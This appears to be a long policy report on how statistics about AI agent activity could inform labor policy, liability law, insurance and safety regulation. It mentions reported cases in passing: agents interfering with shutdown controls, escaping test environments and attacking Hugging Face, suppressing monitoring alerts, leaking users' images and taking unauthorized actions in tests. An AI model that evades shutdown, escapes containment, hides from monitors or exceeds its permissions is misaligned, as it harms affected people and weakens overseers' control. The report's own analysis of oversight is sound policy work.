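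The Census series also has a break. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that in November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions". A firm that used AI only for payroll could answer no in October and yes in December. The growth from 18% to 22% can be compared fairly because both figures come after the change.

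The survey also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months. According to TechInformed, the Bureau of Economic Analysis compared these expectations with what happened. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25%, but it grew by 14%. Expectations were much closer by the fourth quarter of 2025, when over 20% of firms expected to use AI and just over 21% were using it two quarters later. But the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries.

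The Census survey counts a firm as an AI user whether one employee drafts emails with a chatbot or an agent pays every invoice unattended. Developers' data separates these uses somewhat better. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts usage into automation, where people hand over a task, and augmentation, where they work on it with Claude. These categories still don't measure oversight, since someone who asks Claude for a complete report and then checks every line has automated the writing and supervised the result.

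### Activity and output

More AI activity does not mean a proportional increase in finished work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures the difference between the two in software development. It combines Microsoft's records of who used its AI coding tools with public data from GitHub, where developers store and share code, for more than 100,000 developers.

The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer who had not. They used the second developer's record from exactly one year earlier, because a comparison within the same year could have included people who used AI privately. They then measured how weekly activity changed in each pair after the adoption date. As a check, they ran the same analysis on two coding tools that don't use AI and found very small effects.

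Commits, which are bundles of code changes, rose by about 40% when developers used tools that complete a line as they type. The increase reached 140% when they added agents that work alongside them, and 180% when they also added agents that work on their own. The number of projects a developer worked on rose by only 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%.

Comparing 180% with 30% slightly overstates the gap. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an MIT Sloan School of Management article, that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work on their own, because those agents can't release software directly. The 30% growth in releases should therefore be compared with the 140% growth in commits, which is still almost five times as large.

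Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the people who review, combine and launch the code. In their model, if AI multiplies the output of one stage by *A* while human effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of:

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

Here θ is how strongly the next stage depends on the earlier one, and ρ reflects how easily extra code can replace human effort. The estimates imply that ρ is −3, so extra code replaces human effort poorly. If θ is 0.5, an illustrative value, 2.8 times as much code raises the next stage's output by 24%, and an unlimited amount would raise it by only 26%. A token index could climb for years while the amount of finished work barely changed.

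*Who is using AI to code?* (Science, 2026) also reports a modest gain. Using a classifier trained to recognize AI-written code, the researchers estimate that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States. Yet they estimate that AI use raised developers' quarterly code contributions by 3.6%.

Both studies rely largely on public code and miss most of the software that companies write for their own use. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found more new apps overall, but no increase in how much people used them in the first three months. The researchers can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or users haven't found them yet.

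The effect of AI agent activity on demand for workers is uncertain in both direction and size. If reviewing is the bottleneck, more AI-written code could increase demand for experienced reviewers and reduce demand for beginners. The token total would be the same for both groups, so it could not be used to tell for which group demand is rising.

### Activity and jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied jobs directly, using monthly records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million employees at a fixed set of firms. They sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models, which economists call AI exposure. This is unrelated to exposure as the denominator of an incident rate.

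The study found no widespread job losses. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed jobs (0.89/1.10 = 0.81), a gap that had been 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap. Most of the change came from firms hiring fewer young people rather than from more of them leaving.

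The groups behind the 19% reflect what AI could do in each occupation, not what anyone used it for, so the figure doesn't show that activity predicts jobs. A separate test by Brynjolfsson and colleagues comes closer. They entered three measures for each occupation from Anthropic's Economic Index into one regression: overall usage, the automation share and the augmentation share. An automation share one standard deviation higher went with about 10% lower employment among workers aged 22 to 25. For overall usage the figure was about 3%, too small to distinguish from zero, and the augmentation share had no clear effect either.

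How people used AI was more informative than how much they used it, which is what a token index would measure. This test was not a forecast, however, because the usage data dates from 2025 and later, while the employment changes start in November 2022. Much of the decline may have happened before anyone measured usage. The usage data also covers users of only one company's models.

The payroll pattern has other possible causes. The table gives the change in young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations compared with the least exposed fifth, after the researchers controlled for each factor.

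| Controlled for | Difference for ages 22–25 | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points | Yes |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | Yes |
| Remote work | −15 points | Yes |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points | Barely |
| All three | −8 points | No |

Controlling for education halves the estimate. That could mean something else hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may be best at replacing knowledge that people learn from courses and textbooks, in which case the control removes part of AI's real effect. The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, and could have been zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP sample.

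In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that remote work is the main cause of the falling share of junior hires. They analyzed 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Remote work makes beginners harder to supervise and may slow their learning, which gives employers a reason to hire experienced people. Remote work is also most common in the occupations most exposed to AI, and the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77. Considered separately, AI exposure and remote work each predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they considered both together, the remote-work effect remained and the AI effect shrank sharply, often becoming undetectable.

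Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026) describes a second study, by the economist Joshua Mask, that found no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that their result survives a control based on Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work, and that young workers also fell behind in exposed jobs that people can't do from home. When they replicated Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as possible on the ADP data, AI exposure still predicted a decline in junior hiring. They think the disagreement, which remains unresolved, comes from the data, since online profiles and job postings may cover different people than payrolls do. The two teams also define junior workers differently, one by age and the other by position and work history.

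A labor department has to choose a remedy before it is clear why junior hiring fell. If remote work is the main cause, Lambert and Schindler think better management of junior staff could solve much of the problem, while AI as the main cause would call for more drastic policies. An official who saw token use rise as junior hiring fell could easily choose the wrong remedy.

Yet this dispute is also a good argument for activity figures. Exposure scores for AI and remote work overlap so much that researchers struggle to separate the two. Records of which firms actually adopted AI, and when, would let researchers compare remote firms that use AI with remote firms that don't. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* calls for "highly granular, high-quality data on AI adoption" for this reason. Researchers would need the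 data by firm or occupation, which is much more detailed than the totals Brookings proposes to publish.

### Retraining money and unemployment insurance

If AI mainly reduces hiring, retraining money aimed at current employees would miss the people most affected. An index of agent activity by industry and region wouldn't show that these people were young or which occupations they had hoped to enter. Payroll data would show both and is available nearly as quickly. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a Stanford paper, says its main results will be updated every month. Agent activity figures would add much warning only if they changed well before hiring did.

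Unemployment insurance raises a similar problem. In the United States it generally covers people who lost a job after earning enough to qualify, so a graduate who never finds a first job usually receives nothing, however long benefits last. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net for workers* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Ron Wyden, introduced in October, that would extend benefits to 52 weeks, twice the current length, when the jobless rate rises sharply.

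The jobless rate is a lagging indicator, but it measures the loss that unemployment insurance covers. If the trigger for extending benefits had been a rise in AI use, they could have been extended in 2026 while overall employment was still growing. Officials could instead use activity figures in budgeting, as a signal to check whether the insurance fund could afford a sudden increase in claims.

### Making employers report

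Several legislators want employers to report directly how AI has affected jobs. The best-known federal proposal is the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner. It would require major companies and federal agencies to report quarterly on layoffs and other displacement caused by AI, according to Maruccia's *A new bipartisan bill would force companies to reveal how AI is impacting jobs*. The Department of Labor would then publish a report for Congress and the public.

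Other senators prefer to rely more on surveys and voluntary reports. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) describes the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which would add questions about AI to federal surveys and encourage companies to share their adoption data. The bill would require employers to report only whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. The Workforce Transparency Act would set up a Labor Department database of aggregated company data, and firms could decline to take part without penalty. Supporters of that act include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts*. A voluntary database may attract mainly firms with good news, which would make it a poor basis for national estimates.

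None of these bills appears to have become law by autumn 2026. Senators were still seeking support for the PREPARE Act at a hearing on July 29. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that eleven bills from a separate AI package had cleared the House Science Committee, but none had reached the House floor.

New York's legislature went further in June 2026 by passing the AI Labor Information Act, described in the National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System for Tracking AI-Related Job Layoffs* (2026). Businesses with more than 50 employees, and all publicly traded ones, would report each year how many people they had hired or displaced because of AI and how many positions they had left unfilled. They would also describe the tasks that AI performs and any human oversight of it, so this proposal comes closest to creating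 a public record of supervision. Penalties for not reporting could reach $500 a day. As of July 22, Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed the bill. New York already asks employers about automation on its layoff notices.

The question about unfilled positions matters because layoff counts miss most of the pattern in the payroll data. Suppose a firm has 100 junior employees, of whom 20 leave each year, and it normally replaces all of them. If it uses AI and hires only 8 replacements, its junior workforce falls by 12% in a year with no layoffs to report.

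Employers may not know how many of their job cuts AI caused, since interest rates, weak sales and new software can all affect the same decision. SkillSyncer, which tracks layoffs, counted 267 layoff events covering more than 185,000 jobs by July 2026, and AI or automation was cited as a contributing cause in 56% of the events. The share of job losses caused by AI may differ from 56%, because the events differ in size and a contributing cause may be a minor one.

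Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, suggested at the July hearing that the government link firms' survey answers about AI to their actual hiring and wages, according to Roll Call. She also suggested adding each worker's occupation to the wage records that employers already submit. Researchers could then compare firms that use AI with similar firms that don't, and employers wouldn't have to guess how AI had affected their workforces.

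## Use in liability law and insurance

Suppose an accounting firm's AI agent sends $400,000 of a client's money to a fake supplier, and nobody checks the payment. The client's lawyers could use public statistics on agent activity to show that other firms check such payments, or that the agent's developer knew about this kind of mistake. The firm's insurer could use the statistics to set next year's premium.

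### Customary care

To win a negligence claim, the client would have to prove that the firm owed it a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and thereby caused the loss. The standard is what a reasonably careful firm would have done in the same circumstances. Common practice is evidence of that standard, though it may be unclear which practices count for agents. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) lists the use of industry standards to evaluate negligence as a point lawyers may dispute.

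If published figures showed that people approve 95% of agents' supplier payments above $100,000, a client could argue that a firm whose agent made such a payment without approval fell short of ordinary practice. An overall human involvement share of 73% would be almost useless as evidence, because it combines large payments with edits to computer code. Delays in publishing the figures are less of a problem in court than in policymaking, since a trial concerns practice at the time of the loss.

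A company can be negligent even when it follows common practice. In *T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 federal appeals case, two tugboats had lost the barges they were towing in a gale. Neither had a reliable radio for receiving weather forecasts. Most tug companies didn't supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand still found the tugs at fault, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. So the accounting firm could lose even if most of its competitors also left large payments unchecked.

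In a later case, from 1947, Hand compared the cost of a precaution (*B*) with the probability of harm (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*). Failing to take the precaution is careless if:

B < P × L

Courts rarely do this calculation explicitly, but it shows what an incident rate could add to evidence of custom. Suppose a human check costs 50 cents per payment and catches every mistake. If agents misdirect 2 unchecked payments per million, checking is worthwhile for payments above $250,000, so the firm should have checked the $400,000 payment. If they misdirect 0.2 per million, the threshold is $2.5 million, and skipping the check looks reasonable.

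A rate for all firms doesn't prove what happened in one case. In 1945, the highest court in Massachusetts refused to hold a bus company liable for forcing a driver off the road when the main evidence was that it ran the only licensed bus line on that street. In a dispute over a payment made by an agent, the firm's own logs should show whether anyone approved it, and the statistics only help to decide whether someone should have approved it.

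### Why incident counts need a denominator

Four incidents in 2 million unsupervised actions is a rate of 2 per million, while four in 20 million is 0.2 per million. If firms exaggerate human involvement, they will undercount unsupervised actions, and the incident rate for those actions may look too high.

A record with no incidents does not mean that the rate is zero. If each action has a small probability *p* of causing an incident, the chance of none in *n* independent actions is:

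(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If each action has an independent chance *p* of error, the chance of no errors in *n* actions falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*. A firm whose agent has made 6,000 payments without a mistake can rule out rates above roughly 1 in 2,000. After 2 million, it can rule out rates above 1.5 per million.

Agents' actions often aren't independent, because an agent that misunderstands its task may get every later step wrong. If the 2 million actions came from 1,000 runs, and mistakes tend to affect whole runs, the safer calculation uses *n* = 1,000. The firm can then say only that fewer than about 1 run in 333 goes wrong.

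Existing incident lists don't allow these calculations. ITWeb, a technology news site, reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents since 2022, including deleted files, cyber intrusions and agents interfering with shutdown controls. The rate would be 0.03 incidents per million actions if agents took a billion actions in that time, but 0.0003 if they took 100 billion. The 3/*n* rule can't be applied to kinds of incident missing from the database either, because it works only if someone has checked all *n* actions.

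OpenAI's count of image leaks has the same problem. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026) reports that the company had identified 53 instances "to date" in which its agents posted user-provided images to hosting sites. The number is a minimum, since OpenAI was still reviewing its agents' activity. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents leaked 53 ChatGPT-user images onto the internet*, the company did not disclose when the agents had posted them. Without the period and the number of images the agents handled, nobody can calculate a rate or tell whether the problem was getting worse. The count also doesn't show how many agents were involved.

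Growth in an incident list can also mislead. The Orca AI Incident Archive, described in Mynavi News' *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026), has 121 entries for 2025 and 232 for roughly the first nine months of 2026, about 2.6 times as many per month. If agents' activity grew by more than that, incidents per action fell. The archive also includes research, policy developments and software flaws, and only 127 of its 354 entries involve confirmed harm.

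Lists also differ in what they count as an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an incident as an event involving the use of agents that directly or indirectly causes harm. Other lists count attempts. Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* relays an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that tens of thousands of episodes were under investigation, some of them ordinary internal security tests.

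One recent count that does have a denominator comes from tests by the UK AI Security Institute, described in *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review. Agents took unauthorized actions against real projects or people in 10 of 122 runs (8%). With so few runs, the underlying rate could be from about 4% to 15%. The figure isn't a failure rate for commercial products, because the testers had given the agents internet access and disabled some safeguards to see what the agents could do. Investigators found no resulting harm, so these may not be incidents under Ezell and colleagues' definition.

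A list of incidents can show that a risk was foreseeable even without a count of how often agents are used. After 30 published cases of agents wrongly deleting files, a firm that lets an agent delete files without keeping a backup would find it hard to argue that nobody could have expected trouble.

### What a developer knew

Foreseeability is central to the first lawsuit by a US state over cyberattacks by AI agents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, after its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents "over 80 times during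 testing".

No court has ruled on these allegations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that OpenAI itself reported the 80 cases, which are not separately confirmed cyberattacks. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

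California's claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, so the court won't apply the negligence test directly. But the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, and knowing how often agents escape control would help a judge weigh the two. Eighty losses of control in 1,000 test runs would suggest that OpenAI could barely contain its agents, while 80 in 10 million would suggest a rare but potentially severe failure.

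When OpenAI discovered the incidents matters as much as how many there were. California alleges that in the weeks before the July attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped their test environment. If the company ignored the signs, it knew of the danger, but if it missed them, the state can argue only that it should have known. According to a person briefed on the investigation and cited by Gulf News, OpenAI had identified roughly two dozen incidents by mid-September, and the number kept rising as staff went through its logs. Unless the later count uses a looser definition, OpenAI probably discovered many of the 80 after the attack. Those incidents could be evidence of poor monitoring, but not of what the company knew in July.

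The same applies to some of OpenAI's publications. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cites an early October report that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Both appeared after July, so they are better evidence of what OpenAI knew about its continued testing than of what it knew before the attack.

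The count may have little effect on the penalties. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the total would be $400,000. A court might count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

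### Whether companies would disclose less

California's suit draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, so other companies' lawyers may now advise them to publish less. Companies that disclose more already look worse in incident lists. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 incidents from documents that Anthropic published about its models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. Ranking companies by these counts would make Anthropic look seven times as dangerous as OpenAI, and a company that published nothing look perfectly safe. METR warns that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

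Companies were slow to disclose incidents long before California sued OpenAI. In the 59 public cases that Manifold Security compiled, the median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew. Secrecy also carries legal risk, since California's complaints about OpenAI include its alleged refusal to give details of "the full universe of incidents". Days after the suit, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators, with reports to come, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The company linked the agreements to its existing commitments under a White House accord, so they are weak evidence of whether lawsuits discourage disclosure.

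Lawmakers have dealt with this problem in other fields by limiting how litigants can use safety reports. US law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. It also protects data that states compile for certain federal highway safety programs. In *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld the highway rule but read it narrowly, so it doesn't cover records that police or other agencies made for their own purposes.

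A similar rule for agents could protect the figures a company submits to a statistical office while letting victims obtain the original logs. The client in the invoice example would lose little, since the logs are the main evidence of what happened to its payment. To protect a company in OpenAI's position, the rule would have to cover state enforcement as well as damages claims. Covering enforcement would be harder to justify, because it could prevent a regulator from acting on a danger the company had reported.

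A safe harbor gives a company a legal defense if it meets certain conditions. An Ohio law from 2018 does this for companies that suffer a data breach despite following a recognized cybersecurity framework. Lawmakers could offer a similar defense to firms that use agents if they report the agents' activity and incidents and follow recognized safeguards. On October 16, 2026, three US agencies published voluntary practices for controlling highly capable agents, but Eurasia Review notes that these are mainly for training and evaluation, so they would be a poor guide for an accounting firm. A safe harbor that required only reporting would also protect firms that supervise their agents badly.

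### How insurers could use the figures

Insurers set prices for groups, so they can use a population rate even though it can't prove fault in a single case. The expected cost of claims is the exposure multiplied by the incident rate and the average loss. Suppose a firm expects its agent to make a million payments next year, and the average mistake costs $20,000. The table shows what an insurer might infer from different records for similar agents.

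| Record | Estimated rate per million | Plausible range (95%) | Expected cost of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 incidents in 2 million payments | 2 | 0.5 to 5.1 | $40,000 |
| 4 incidents in 20 million payments | 0.2 | 0.05 to 0.5 | $4,000 |
| No incidents in 2 million payments | 0 | 0 to 1.5 | Up to $30,000 |

Two million clean payments therefore don't justify charging as little as the insurer could with four mistakes in 20 million.

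The unit of exposure has to match the loss. Car insurers measure exposure by the number of vehicles covered for a year. For agents, the number of tool calls would be a poor measure because a harmless coding task can take hundreds of them, while one call can empty a bank account. The number or value of payments would suit the accounting firm better.

Public figures would help most with firms whose own records are short. Insurers commonly combine a firm's record with the average for similar firms. If the average rate is *r*, and the insurer gives it as much weight as *k* actions of the firm's own experience, the estimate for a firm with *x* incidents in *n* actions is:

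(x + rk) / (n + k)

If *r* is 2 per million and *k* is one million (both illustrative), a firm with 100,000 clean payments gets an estimate of 1.8 per million, close to the average. A firm with 10 million clean payments gets 0.18 per million. Without a public average, an insurer would have almost no basis for pricing the smaller firm's coverage.

Incident lists can't supply the average loss because they omit most small losses and rarely give amounts. ITWeb reports a forecast by the research firm Gartner that at least 70% of organizations using agents in live operations will have a significant incident by 2029, partly because of inadequate controls. An insurer can't tell from this forecast whether a typical claim would be for $5,000 or $5 million. Insurers' own claims records would be better, but they exclude uninsured firms and accumulate slowly.

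Some insurers have avoided the risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for excluding harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Those policies mainly cover injuries, property damage and claims such as defamation, so the $400,000 payment would more likely come under cyber, crime or professional liability cover. Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that launched publicly in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard.

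Insurers with an accurate average rate of loss could still face many claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $100,000. It expects ten claims a year, or $1 million. If the firms' losses are independent, more than 20 claims will occur in fewer than one year in 500. But if all the firms use the same model and a single flaw causes every loss, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $100 million in one year out of 100. The average is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart an insurer would need figures on how much agent activity depends on each model. Developers could report these figures without revealing anything about individual customers.

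## Use in safety rules, and publication versus confidential reporting

An insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk of AI agents, but a safety regulator that does so may fail to prevent an accident. A regulator could use agent activity statistics to choose what to inspect, set thresholds that trigger extra duties, decide whether to require human review, and judge whether AI development should slow down.

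AI companies' use of agents for their own research is a good test of all four uses, because two developers have published figures on it and outsiders have examined some of the evidence. It also matters because better AI systems can help researchers build still better ones, a feedback loop the companies call recursive self-improvement. Chan and colleagues warn that this loop could bring dangerous capabilities faster than safety research or institutions can respond, although it could also produce better tools for oversight.

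### What the two companies measured

Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index in September 2026 to measure how much of its AI research and development (R&D) Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research organization Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, Claude does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used Slack messages and other internal work records. Anthropic's own models made the ratings.

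Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work in August was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Since a person supervises AL4 work by definition, the 26% isn't a share of unsupervised research. It also doesn't measure how carefully anyone supervised.

The headline share counts work only once it crosses a boundary, so it can jump after a small improvement. If half of a company's tasks are near the top of AL3 and a slightly better model moves them all to AL4, the share that AI leads rises by 50 percentage points, but the average level rises by only 0.5. Publishing the share at every level would let readers see how much work was close to the boundary.

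Claude's ratings of its own contribution may also be wrong. BusinessToday reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods across companies. If one in ten AL3 tasks were wrongly rated AL4, the true share in August would be about 19%, still far above February's. To rule out a change of rater as the cause of the rise, Anthropic could have one model rate both months' records.

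OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) appeared on September 6, eleven days before Anthropic's index, and used different measures. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for less time than humans worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent computing a day at public prices. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the 3.1 ratio measures how much work researchers delegate to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

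OpenAI also used an automated classifier to measure whether the work succeeded on tasks with a known outcome. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. A later edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that the share of such tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 13% in March to 35% in October.

The share of all tasks that agents complete on their own and the share of successful tasks that needed a person have different denominators. If 60 of 100 long tasks succeed, 28 of them without help, the first share is 28% and the second is 53%. A company could truthfully use either number as its headline.

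### What people used the figures to argue

Anthropic published the index five days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. The company argued that the public needed more information while the world considered slowing AI development. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in June Anthropic had used another figure, that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's code, in a paper calling for a verifiable global way to slow or pause development.

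OpenAI used its figures to argue that the law should require AI companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules that same weekend (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). But OpenAI also used the figures to claim a technical success, announcing that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern".

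Outsiders have drawn opposite conclusions from the same kinds of data. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's results on real research tasks to argue that influential forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an extrapolation from Anthropic's data in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and automation is nearly complete by the end of that year.

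Such extrapolations depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 51% the following February. An S-shaped curve, the usual pattern for the spread of a new technology, reaches 92% if drawn through the same two points.

### Setting a threshold

A regulator worried about recursive self-improvement might want extra safeguards to apply once AI progress reached a certain speed, but the index can't measure that speed. Anthropic found that human review had become the slowest step as Claude wrote more code. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which holds that the parts of a process that don't get faster limit the speed of the whole.

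Assume that the index measures shares of working time, that AL4 work takes no human time at all, and that AL3 work goes *s* times faster than before. In August, about 10% of the work was below AL3 and 64% was at AL3, so research would speed up by a factor of:

1 / (0.10 + 0.64/s)

The same 26% is consistent with research going 1.35 times as fast as before if AL3 work is no faster, 1.9 times if AL3 work is 1.5 times as fast, and 3.2 times if AL3 work is 3 times as fast.

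METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on about eleven weeks of work by METR's staff, who had access to Anthropic's internal data and researchers. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but with less certainty.

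Even this evidence would be awkward to use in a legal threshold. In one of METR's main results, Anthropic's benchmark scores have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A law that imposed duties once the best estimate reached 2 would exempt Anthropic, but a law that imposed them whenever a company couldn't rule out a factor of 2 would cover it. The second rule would give companies a reason to measure more precisely, but it would burden some that are well below the threshold. A company close to a threshold also has a motive to choose favorable measurements.

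In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that Anthropic might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

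A threshold law would have to specify what evidence is required, as well as the number. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Even if all 16 had given the same answer and were a random sample, up to 17% of the staff could have disagreed. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of how Anthropic framed the questions.

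### Choosing what to inspect

Inspections can rely on less precise statistics than safety rules can, because an inspector misled by a figure wastes some time but imposes no new duty. Based on Anthropic's figures, inspectors could begin with its monitoring system, which flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach human reviewers.

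An inspector could read a random sample of the rest. If 300 transcripts contained no serious problem, the inspector could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the flagged transcripts had one, but there could still be almost 1,000 with serious problems each week. To rule out more than ten a week, the inspector would have to read about 30,000 transcripts. Random checks could therefore show that a monitor fails often, but not that it occasionally misses something terrible.

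OpenAI's breakdown by type of work would help inspectors narrow their search. Agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code to run finished models. Inspectors might start with the last group, where people have the most to correct. But failures there may be obvious, whereas an agent that overlooks a warning during training may leave no sign of the mistake, so success rates should be only one factor in choosing where to inspect.

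### Deciding whether to require human review

Anthropic thinks it is too early for governments to mandate particular forms of supervision, such as human approval of every action. For people to spend five seconds on each of the billion decisions that its internal agents made in August would have taken about 1.4 million hours, or a month's full-time work for some 8,700 people. Anthropic has a commercial interest in avoiding such a rule, but a regulator would get the same result from the same figures.

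A rule requiring a minimum amount of human involvement could also penalize improvement. Anthropic found that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If a rule had required an average of at least four, Anthropic would have complied in August and broken it in December. However, an agent can complete a task and still act unsafely, for example by reading files it had no permission to open.

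An outcome-based rule would set a result that oversight must achieve and let the company choose the method. For example, a company might have to block at least 80% of the dangerous commands that testers plant in its agents' work. Judging by Anthropic's own experiment with planted commands, auto mode would pass and manual approval would fail. Under a rule that required human approval, the results would be reversed. The outcome-based rule comes closer to measuring the oversight gap because it tests whether oversight works.

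Regulators would then need different statistics, such as the share of planted commands that a company caught, how long staff took to stop an agent, and how many defects reached use. They would also need enough tests. To show with 95% confidence that its monitor catches at least 95% of planted commands, a company would need the monitor to catch 59 in a row.

Planted commands test only for dangers that testers have imagined, and nobody should wait to count outcomes when a single failure could be catastrophic. Companies rarely decide whether to start a large training run or release a model, so requiring a named person to approve each of these decisions would be a small burden. OpenAI says that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems. A sensible law could require human approval for those decisions and use outcome standards for the billion small ones.

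### Judging whether development should slow

If companies agreed to slow down, or a government told them to, somebody would have to check that they had. OpenAI's report suggests that checking only the restricted models could be misleading. On August 7, the company restricted work on its Astra model because early evidence suggested that it might have critical cyberattack capabilities. The following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training workloads OpenAI analyzed fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall.

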